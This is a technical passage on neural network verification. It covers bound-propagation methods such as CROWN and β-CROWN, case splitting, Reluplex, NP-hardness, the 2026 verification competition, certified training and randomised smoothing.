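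Salman and colleagues show that this amounts to giving the lower line the same slope as the upper one, here 1/2. Zhang and colleagues found that letting the slopes differ increased the distance within which CROWN could certify an image by an average of 19% to 26% on large ReLU networks, but took up to about twice the computing time. The distances were still small. For a seven-layer network classifying small colour photographs, the average rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169, which is less than half of one colour step if pixel values span a range of 1.

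Xu and colleagues replaced CROWN's rule for choosing slopes with optimisation, in a method now known as α-CROWN. It adjusts all the slopes by following the gradient of the final bound, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early gives a looser bound that is still sound.

Linear programming, a general technique for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can use both lower sides of each triangle at once. For fixed limits l and u, α-CROWN with the best slopes gives the same output bound. But α-CROWN can also use the slopes to tighten l and u in the earlier layers, so it sometimes gives a tighter bound than a linear program that takes those limits as given. It also runs well on graphics processors, unlike linear programming solvers.

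| Method | Range found for y (true range 0 to 2) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0 to 4 | About two runs of the network |
| Zonotopes | −1 to 3 | One more symbol per unstable neuron, carried through all later layers |
| CROWN | −2 to 3 | A backward pass for each neuron; grows as m²n³ for m layers of n neurons |
| α-CROWN | 0 to 3 | CROWN's backward passes, repeated at every tuning step |
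| Triangles with linear programming | 0 to 3 | A separate optimisation problem for each limit on each neuron |

For comparison, an ordinary run of the network takes about mn² operations. Zhang and colleagues still needed only about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons.

### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

None of the methods in the table gives an upper bound below 3, and tuning cannot change this, because each method relaxes the neurons separately, replacing the graph of ReLU with a convex region that contains it. A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. At the input (1, 0), the value 1.5 is inside the triangle for both neurons, so any method that uses a separate convex region for each neuron must allow y = 3.

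Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of verifiers has this limit, including several that work with the dual problem. To measure how much the limit matters, they computed the best possible bound of this kind by solving exact linear programs for every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

One network, trained to resist attacks, classified handwritten digits using two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1. An attack caused errors on 15.86% of the test images. A fast relaxation could not rule out errors on 71.34% of the images, and the best possible single-neuron relaxation could not rule them out on 61.59%. An exact solver with an hour per problem reduced this to 34.37%. So for at least 27% of the images, the network was provably robust, but no single-neuron relaxation could prove it.

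The gap between the exact error and the error given by a relaxation depends on how the network was trained, though. When the same architecture was trained using a relaxation, the exact error was 14.45% and the best relaxation gave 17.24%.

This barrier applies to methods that treat ReLU as a function of the single number z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it by relaxing each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, using the known range of every input to that sum. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so h₁ can't exceed 1 + x₂ and h₂ can't exceed 1 − x₂. Adding these bounds gives y ≤ 2, which proves the property while still treating the neurons one by one.

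### Relaxing neurons together

Another way past the barrier is to bound several neurons jointly. All four expressions whose maximum is y, namely 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁, are at most x₁ + 1 on the input square. Hence

$$h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 1 \le 2,$$

where separate lines gave x₁ + 2. The gain comes from knowing that z₁ and z₂ can't both be large, since |z₁| + |z₂| never exceeds 2. A joint relaxation that knew only that each lies between −2 and 2 would do no better than the separate triangles.

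Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) analyze a similar case in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. Their network computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle gives an upper limit of 1.5. Relaxing the ReLU together with the inputs of both neurons in its layer gives the exact limit, 1. They cite an earlier proof that the triangle cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers.

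Joint bounds take a lot of computation. If a verifier bounds every sum and difference within a group of neurons, it needs 4 extra bounds for a group of two, 20 for a group of three and 72 for a group of four. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore choose only two or three neurons from one layer to bound jointly. They rank the neurons by how much the looseness of their bounds appears to affect the output. In a small worked example, the property required an output of at least 0. Single-neuron bounds gave a lower limit of −0.15, and joint bounds on two neurons raised it to 0.1, which proved the property.

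They added the method to the verifier Marabou, as the step that computes its initial bounds, and ran 344 robustness queries on digit classifiers:

| Initial bounds | Queries solved, of 344 | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron only | 202 | 751 seconds |
| Joint bounds for a few neurons | 301 | 619 seconds |
| Joint bounds for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 seconds |

The advantage varied by network and query. On a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, a few joint bounds raised the number of queries solved from 33 to 98 out of 100. On easy queries, they often only added time. On one network with multiplication and softmax operations, bounding nearly all neurons jointly solved all 36 queries, while the selective method solved 29. The total number of queries also overstates the breadth of the evidence, since 144 of them concern a single image.

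The leading verifiers combine these ideas. The tool α,β-CROWN, which placed first in the 2026 competition reported by Ladner and colleagues, still computes its bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN. It tightens them with cutting planes, extra linear constraints that remove impossible values, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose to prove the property.

Mao and colleagues prove that joint relaxation can also give loose bounds, even with the best convex relaxation of whole layers. In their example, the first part of a network maps the input square to a triangle with spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The second part computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is never below 1 on that shape. But any convex region that contains both tips also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the value is 0. Scaling up the output weights makes the error in the bound arbitrarily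 large.

No convex relaxation is complete unless it covers the entire network, even if it relaxes several layers jointly. If it covers only a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, Mao and colleagues can separate two parts of the network with layers that copy their input, until no group of jointly relaxed layers spans both parts. A verifier that must always reach an answer therefore has to split the problem into cases. Joint relaxation can still reduce the number of cases. In Mao and colleagues' worst-case comparison, the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron one and sometimes needs exponentially fewer, but it takes too much computation for large networks.

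## Getting an exact answer by case splitting

Case splitting finds the exact answers that convex bounds can miss, much like the earlier proof by cases for Bollig's small network. The verifier considers two cases for a ReLU neuron: on (input at least zero) and off (input at most zero). The neuron needs no relaxation in either case. The verifier computes bounds for each case and splits a case further only if its bounds fail to prove the property.

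In the two-neuron network, y is the sum of h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the property is that y stays below 2.5. Separate lines for the two neurons gave an upper limit of 3. Splitting the first neuron and then, where necessary, the second gives the following:

| First neuron | Second neuron | y is at most | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | not split | h₂ | 2 |
| on | not split | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | 3 |
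| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

The first row proves the property whenever the first neuron is off. The second row is inconclusive, so the verifier splits that case on the second neuron and replaces the row with the last two. Two neurons have four on-off patterns, but the verifier needs only three cases because the first covers both settings of the second neuron.

This procedure is called branch and bound. It is complete for ReLU networks because a case in which every neuron is fixed is a linear program, and a solver can compute its exact maximum. Stopping early still gives a valid bound, which is the largest upper limit among the open and closed cases. That bound is 3 after one split and 2 after two.

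### One binary variable per unstable neuron

The same search can be handed to a general-purpose optimiser as a mixed-integer program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a binary variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output h must satisfy

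$$h \ge 0,\quad h \ge z,\quad h \le u\,a,\quad h \le z - l\,(1 - a),\quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

With a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h = z. With a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, which forces h = 0. Stable neurons need no binary variable. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the whole problem is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } & h_1 + h_2 \quad \text{with } -1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1,\quad a_1, a_2 \in \{0,1\},\\
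& h_1 \ge 0,\quad h_1 \ge x_1 + x_2,\quad h_1 \le 2a_1,\quad h_1 \le x_1 + x_2 + 2(1 - a_1),\\
& h_2 \ge 0,\quad h_2 \ge x_1 - x_2,\quad h_2 \le 2a_2,\quad h_2 \le x_1 - x_2 + 2(1 - a_2).
\end{aligned}$$

The exact answer is 2. An optimiser usually starts by letting a₁ and a₂ take any value from 0 to 1. The constraints then allow h to be at most z/2 + 1, which is the upper side of the triangle from bound propagation. The optimiser therefore starts from the same limit of 3 and has to branch on the binary variables. Tighter l and u give a tighter starting limit. This is why α,β-CROWN, which uses mixed-integer programs for smaller networks, first computes l and u with α-CROWN, as Ladner and colleagues describe.

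A second encoding is for SMT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a logical formula about numbers. Each neuron becomes a condition that either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. The formula also includes the violation, here y ≥ 2.5, so the property is again proved if the formula is unsatisfiable.

### Reluplex

General-purpose solvers did badly on these encodings. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried eight simple queries on two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two of the four SMT solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. The optimiser Gurobi solved three within about a second and timed out on the rest. According to its logs, the queries that timed out were the ones where it had to split. Reluplex, their own solver, solved all eight in between 2 and 93 seconds each.

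Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to satisfy linear constraints by repairing one violated constraint at a time. It gives every neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets them disagree for a while. The paper's worked example looks for an x between 0 and 1 for which ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is between 0.5 and 1. The search starts with every value at 0 and proceeds as follows:

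1. The output is too low, so raise it to 0.5.
2. The sum no longer matches, so raise the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron's input is still 0, so raise it to 0.5.
4. The input must equal x, so set x to 0.5.
5. The second neuron's input must equal −x, so set it to −0.5. Its output of 0 is already right.

All constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found its answer without splitting any neuron. It splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. Each split tightens the bounds on other neurons, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons left no others to split. When a contradiction appears, Reluplex can sometimes trace it to an earlier split and undo several splits at once.

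### Using the split as a constraint

Reluplex relies on simplex steps, which are slow for large networks. CROWN is much faster, but it can't enforce the assumption that defines a case. It can replace a split neuron with its linear formula, but it then searches for the worst input in the whole input set, including inputs outside the case.

This did no harm in the table above, but it causes a problem in the two-stage network from the discussion of CROWN. In that network, p − q equals h₂ − h₃, where h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). This difference never exceeds 2. In the case where both neurons are on, h₂ − h₃ becomes 2(x₁ − x₂), whose maximum over the whole input square is 4, a worse bound than without splitting. But both neurons can be on only if x₁ = x₂, so the true value in this case is 0.

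Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this with a multiplier for each split. Since x₂ − x₁ is at least zero in this case, adding β(x₂ − x₁) for any β ≥ 0 can only raise the quantity to be bounded:

$$h_2 - h_3 \;\le\; 2(x_1 - x_2) + \beta\,(x_2 - x_1) \;=\; (2 - \beta)(x_1 - x_2) \;\le\; 2\,|2 - \beta|.$$

The limit is 4 when β = 0, as before, and 0 when β = 2, which is the exact answer. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune the multipliers together with α-CROWN's slopes.

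Like α-CROWN, β-CROWN can match or beat the bounds from a linear program, even one that includes the split constraints. Wang and colleagues found it up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming. The multipliers are also needed for completeness. Some combinations of splits can't be satisfied by any input, and plain CROWN can't detect many of them, so a search using it may fix every neuron and still have open cases.

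### Choosing what to split

A split that doesn't tighten the bound leaves two problems as hard as the original. Ten rounds of such splits leave 1,024 of them, so the choice of neuron matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues tested two rules for choosing it. BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and takes the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching takes BaBSR's best few candidates, computes the bounds that would follow from splitting each, and picks the one with the largest improvement.

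A verifier can also split the input set. In the running example, cutting the square at x₁ = 0.5 is enough. Below 0.5, the earlier bound x₁ + 2 is under 2.5. From 0.5 upwards, both neurons' inputs lie between −0.5 and 2, and the new lines give

$$y \le 1.6x_1 + 0.8 \le 2.4.$$

Splitting inputs takes two cases instead of three, but it could never prove the sharper claim that y is at most 2. However small the pieces, the one containing the corner (1, 1) leaves the second neuron unstable, and that neuron's line keeps the bound slightly above 2. Splitting neurons proves the claim with the same three cases as before. Input splitting is also impractical for images, where halving the range of each of 3,000 inputs would create 2³⁰⁰⁰ pieces. The tool PyRAT therefore splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

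Sometimes a verifier can discard part of a case without splitting it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN that removes regions where the property is already settled and tightens the limits on what remains. In the example, it would discard every input with x₁ below 0.5 and recompute the lines for the rest, which again gives 2.4. The α,β-CROWN team reports that Clip-and-Verify cut the problem size and total running time by more than half for one family of controller stability properties.

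Cutting planes also help to avoid splits. For example, adding the joint bound h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 to the mixed-integer program above lowers the starting limit from 3 to 2. Cuts can also relate the binary variables. In the two-stage network, h₂ and h₃ are never both positive, so a₂ + a₃ ≤ 1 is valid and rules out a quarter of the first stage's on-off patterns. α,β-CROWN includes a method called BICCOS that infers such cuts from the branch-and-bound search, so work done in one branch can shorten the search in others.

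### Why no verifier is fast on every network

These improvements still leave the worst case exponential, and no algorithm can make it polynomial unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

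Let the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for A, B and C, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "A or B or not C" fails only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, so one neuron can detect its failure:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - (1 - x_3)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1 - x_2).$$

When every input is 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if its clause fails and 0 otherwise. The network has one such neuron per clause, and its output y₁ is 1 minus their sum. Then y₁ ≥ 1 exactly when every clause holds.

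A verifier's inputs range over all numbers from 0 to 1, however, and setting every input to 0.5 would satisfy any clause. A second output has to exclude such values:

$$y_2 = \sum_i \bigl(0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x_i)\bigr).$$

Each term is zero if xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, which is a standard verification query. With c clauses and v variables, the network has only c + 2v neurons, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly. This makes verification NP-hard. The search for a counterexample is also in NP, because given the right on-off pattern, a linear program can find the input in polynomial time.

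Katz and colleagues published a similar proof, but the constraint meant to force inputs towards 0 or 1 does not work as printed. It requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, which is true for every x from 0 to 1 when ε is small. The result still holds, because replacing this constraint with the second output above fixes the proof.

The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 competition uses this construction with random formulas of up to 100 variables, of which 50 formulas are known in advance to have solutions and 50 to have none. Four tools answered all 100 queries correctly. NNV and N2v found an input for all 50 solvable formulas but proved none of the other 50 unsolvable. A single input is enough to show that a formula has a solution, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every assignment. The four perfect scores also show that not every instance of an NP-hard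 problem is difficult, even though no known method avoids exponential time on all of them.

### Why solvers visit so few patterns

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons and so up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of those patterns are impossible because of a geometric limit. For example, three neurons have eight on-off combinations, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so with two inputs at least one combination never occurs. With five inputs, the 50 neurons in the first layer can produce at most 2,369,936 patterns, out of about 10¹⁵ combinations. The input set of a particular property usually makes many neurons stable, which rules out more patterns.

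Solvers also don't need to visit every possible pattern. For Property 3, which forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead, Reluplex proved 42 networks safe with an average of 1,240 splits and 11 minutes each. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 22. A case that closes after 22 splits leaves 278 neurons free, so one proof covers up to 2²⁷⁸ patterns. Other properties took much more work. Property 1 needed about 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours per network for the 41 networks Reluplex finished, and it timed out on four more. Even so, the largest depth Katz and colleagues list for any property is 69.

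Some of the ACAS Xu queries originally took days or never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) answered all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds each. Part of the speed-up comes from graphics processors. Developers have also had years to tune their tools to this benchmark, so the speed-up on unfamiliar networks may be smaller.

### The 2026 competition

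Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools in the 2026 competition, up from seven in the previous year's ranking. The regular track contained 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks, and an extended track brought the total to 3,618. A tool earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible score. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds but never splits.

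| Tool | Score | Queries decided, of 3,373 | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Searching for failures works fairly well without case splitting, but most of the proofs needed something stronger than plain bounds. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because some benchmarks leave out queries that CROWN could prove.

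α,β-CROWN decided 94% of the regular track, but that percentage says little about any particular network. Almost a third of the queries come from one benchmark, safeNLP, which uses sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. The winner decided all 1,080 of them, and 91% of the rest. Of the 209 queries it left open, 77 concern two small vision transformers, and 63 concern image classifiers for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet datasets. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers it found 36 counterexamples in 45 queries, and no tool proved anything.

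Verifiers also differ in which queries they solve, which a ranking doesn't show. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers. Of 2,500 queries on ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits, at least one of the five CPU-based tools solved 1,913, but all five solved only 42. The three GPU-based tools overlapped more, with at least one solving 2,308 and all three solving 948. König found the same pattern in the results of the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many queries that the other could not. It is therefore worth trying another tool when a query times out in the winning one.

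### Network size is a poor guide to difficulty

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Those properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel can affect only a three-by-three patch of positions in VGG16's first layer, or 576 of about 3.2 million neurons. The other neurons in that layer keep their values, so they can't be unstable. The changes spread in later layers, but the verifier still starts with a far smaller problem than the parameter count suggests.

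An ACAS Xu network, by contrast, has only about 13,000 parameters, yet some of its queries ran for days in 2017. The properties being checked let all five inputs vary over wide ranges, which leaves many neurons unstable. The number of unstable neurons over the input set therefore predicts difficulty better than the parameter count does.

Even the function that a network computes doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. Li and Nguyen's tool ReluSplitter, whose output became a benchmark in the competition, takes a network and a property and produces an equivalent network on which the property is harder to prove. It does so by making stable neurons unstable. A simple identity shows that this is always possible. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always on and simply returns z. Then

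$$z = 2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - z).$$

The two new neurons together return exactly what the old one did, but both are unstable. At z = 2, using a separate triangle relaxation for each allows their combined output to be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, while the original neuron allowed only 2.

The benchmark's 120 queries use original and altered networks, including ACAS Xu networks, and verifiers get three times the original time limit on the altered ones. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still decided all 120, proving the property in 96. SuperSimple, which can't split the new neurons, proved 28 of those 96. If a verifier fails on a network, its developer might therefore look for an equivalent network with fewer unstable neurons before concluding that the property is too hard to verify.

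## Certifying networks too large for exact search

When exact search fails on a network, its developer can train another one whose properties are easier to prove, an approach called certified training. The developer can instead accept a statistical guarantee, which has a stated chance of being wrong or allows a stated share of exceptions.

Training a network to resist attacks does not make its robustness provable. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm searches for a small change to each training image that raises the network's error, and the network learns from the changed image. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network correctly classified 72.41% of the test images under a strong suite of attacks that could change every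 colour value by up to 2/255. But the verifier α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, proved robustness for none of the first ten, and Melis and colleagues list the provable share as about zero. Ten images are a small sample, since a verifier that could prove robustness for 20% of all images would still fail on ten in a row about one time in ten.

### Training on interval bounds

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which for classifiers is usually cross-entropy. If c is the correct class, the loss on an image is

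$$L = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{-(f_c - f_j)}\Bigr).$$

It is small when the correct class leads every other class by a wide margin. Certified training replaces each margin with a lower bound m_j that holds for the whole box around the image:

$$L_{\text{IBP}} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{-m_j}\Bigr).$$

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is interval arithmetic applied to a network. The loss computed from the margins m_j is at least as large as the loss on any image in the box, because no image in the box has a margin below m_j. Once every m_j is positive, the bounds prove that the decision is robust. To keep training stable, developers start with a box of size zero and widen it over many passes through the data.

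The two-neuron network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows how this changes a network and why it reduces accuracy. Its interval limit is 4, twice the true maximum, because the two neurons peak at opposite values of x₂. Reducing the weight of x₂ in both neurons from 1 to 0.1 lowers the limit to 2.2 and leaves the true maximum at 2. Such changes reduce the interval loss, but the network now barely responds to x₂, so it loses most of any information x₂ carries about the class.

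### Mixing bounds with attacks

Newer methods use the interval loss only in part. MTL-IBP combines it with the loss L_adv on an image found by an attack, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}} + (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

This α is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. Suppose there are two classes, the attack reduces the margin to 0.5, and interval arithmetic can only show that the margin stays above −1. The attack loss is then 0.47, the interval loss is 1.31, and the true worst-case loss is between them. With α = 0.1, the mixed loss is 0.56. SABR also combines attacks with interval arithmetic, but computes the intervals over a smaller box centred on an image the attack found.

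A low mixed loss does not prove that the network is robust, because the attack may have missed the image with the highest loss. The final guarantee comes from running a sound verifier on the trained network, so a missed image does not weaken it.

The choice of α determines how much accuracy the network loses. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.05 and 0.0005 in a related loss function on TinyImageNet. Accuracy on unmodified images rose as α fell. The share of images they could certify also rose at first, but dropped sharply once α became too small.

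### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

In practice, interval bounds, the loosest, have worked best for training networks, even though CROWN's bounds are usually tighter. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the relative smoothness and continuity of interval bounds.

CROWN's rule for choosing slopes can make a bound jump when the network hardly changes. In the earlier example with h₂ − h₃, the limits of h₃ were −2 and 2, so CROWN chose slope 1 and an upper bound of 4. Subtracting 0.01 from that neuron's input changes the limits to −2.01 and 1.99. The negative limit is now larger in magnitude, so the slope switches to 0 and the bound drops to 2. Training relies on using the gradient to predict the effects of small steps, and the gradient doesn't predict such a jump. The interval bound is 2 in both cases.

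Melis and colleagues point to evidence that training on intervals tightens the network's interval bounds, while training on other relaxations does not.

### What provability costs in accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only those for which a verifier also proves local robustness. Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained network for radius 2/255 had a standard accuracy of 88.67%, while a network of the same design trained for provability had a standard accuracy of 79.21% and a certified accuracy of 65.08%. At 8/255, standard accuracy was 73.55% with adversarial training and 53.69% with training for provability, which gave a certified accuracy of 35.84%.

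Their method, AD-CERT, replaces the attack part of MTL-IBP's loss. The new network learns to give each attacked image the class probabilities that the adversarially trained network gives the original. Training on an ordinary label always favors a larger margin, whereas training on probabilities of, for example, 0.9 and 0.1 sets a target margin of log 9, or about 2.2. AD-CERT raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet by an average of 0.37 percentage points over the best earlier ReLU networks. But Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant, because retraining with a different random seed can produce them.

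Some of the field's apparent progress also reflects how carefully each team tuned its method. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues used 300 tuning trials to raise the standard accuracy of CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, from 71.52% to 76.78% and its certified accuracy from 53.97% to 59.86%. At 8/255, a well-tuned network trained on plain intervals reached 35.35% certified accuracy, about the same as the newer methods.

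Published figures are probably also too high, because researchers often choose their settings on the same test images they report. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, every method they tested at 2/255 did worse. Setting aside a fifth of the training images for this may explain some of the drop.

A different architecture can help more than a better loss. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list at 8/255 is 40.39%, for SortNet, which does not use ReLU. No SortNet output can change by more than the largest change in any input. If the top score leads by more than 2ε, no other class can overtake it within distance ε, so running the network once is enough to prove that the prediction is robust. SortNet's advantage depends on the radius, however, and its certified accuracy at 2/255 is only 56.94%.

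The networks in these experiments are small. Most have seven layers, and the largest images, from TinyImageNet, are 64 by 64 pixels and fall into 200 classes. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues' best certified accuracy at 1/255 was 30.67%, with 39.75% standard accuracy. The 18 competition proofs for VGG16, a far larger network that classifies full-size ImageNet photographs, cover only selected queries, so they do not give a certified accuracy.

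### Fragile networks and unfinished proofs

An image can fail to count towards certified accuracy either because a counterexample exists or because the verifier ran out of time. The 2026 competition's certified-training benchmark makes it possible to distinguish these cases. Ladner and colleagues report results for its six networks, all trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

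In the table below, "fragile" is the standard accuracy minus the certified and timed-out shares. If all the remaining queries ended with a counterexample, the fragile images are those that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after some permitted change.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard | Certified | Timed out | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ordinary | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
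| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ordinary | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

At 2/255, the wider network has higher standard accuracy than the ordinary one, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. The certified figure is lower because timeouts more than doubled, while the share of fragile images is nearly the same for both. The true share of robust images lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the ordinary network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one, so the wide network may be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy.

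At 8/255, certified accuracy is low mostly because the network's true robust accuracy is low. The verifier found counterexamples for about a fifth of all test images and left little more than 1% undecided, so a faster verifier would hardly change the result.

Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with De Palma's method, CC-Dist, under identical conditions at a perturbation size of 2/255. The CC-Dist network withstood attacks on slightly more images than the AD-CERT network (69.97% against 68.38%), but the verifier certified a smaller share of images for it (59.80% against 65.20%). The CC-Dist network is therefore harder to verify, but these figures don't show that it is easier to fool.

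Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. Longer time limits can reduce timeouts but require much more computing time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy unchanged. They argue that certified training should aim for networks that can be verified quickly instead of relying on ever longer searches.

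### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no bounds on individual neurons, so it works with networks of any size and design. It builds a new classifier g from the existing network f. To classify an image x, g runs f on many noisy copies of x and returns the class that f outputs most often. Each copy is made by adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.

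Suppose f assigns class c to a noisy copy of the image x with probability p above one half. If an attacker moves x by a Euclidean distance r (the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values), how far can the probability of class c fall?

Measure position along the direction of the attacker's move, with x at 0. Moving the image by r moves the centre of the noise from 0 to r, which makes noisy images further along this direction more likely and those behind less likely. The fall is therefore largest if f assigns class c to exactly the noisy images furthest back, those up to some cut-off t. For these to have probability p before the move, the cut-off must be t = σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the move, the probability of class c is

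$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t - r}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Every other network with the same p loses less, so g returns class c everywhere within this radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p.

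Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it. It uses a small first batch of noisy copies to identify the likely class, then a separate large batch to calculate a lower limit for p at a chosen error probability. The number of samples in the large batch caps the radius, even when they all agree. With 100,000 samples and an error probability of 0.001, the lower limit can be at most 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, because if p were any smaller, the chance of all the samples agreeing would be less than 0.001. The largest radius it can certify is therefore about 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would raise the cap only to about 4.3σ.

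The error probability applies to each image separately, so certifying 10,000 images with an error probability of 0.001 can produce up to ten wrong certificates on average.

The guarantee covers only g, so a developer who certifies g but deploys f to save time has no guarantee. Each prediction from g requires many passes through the network, and a certificate requires even more. At 1,000 images a second, a certificate that uses 100,000 samples takes 100 seconds. Near the edge of the certified radius, the leading class may have a probability barely above one half, so a prediction based on a small sample can pick the wrong class.

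### From Euclidean distance to boxes

De Palma notes that smoothing is most effective for Euclidean distance. The certified accuracies above are instead for boxes in which every colour value can change by up to ε. In d dimensions, a corner of such a box is at Euclidean distance ε√d from the centre, so a certified Euclidean radius r covers the box only if ε is at most r/√d.

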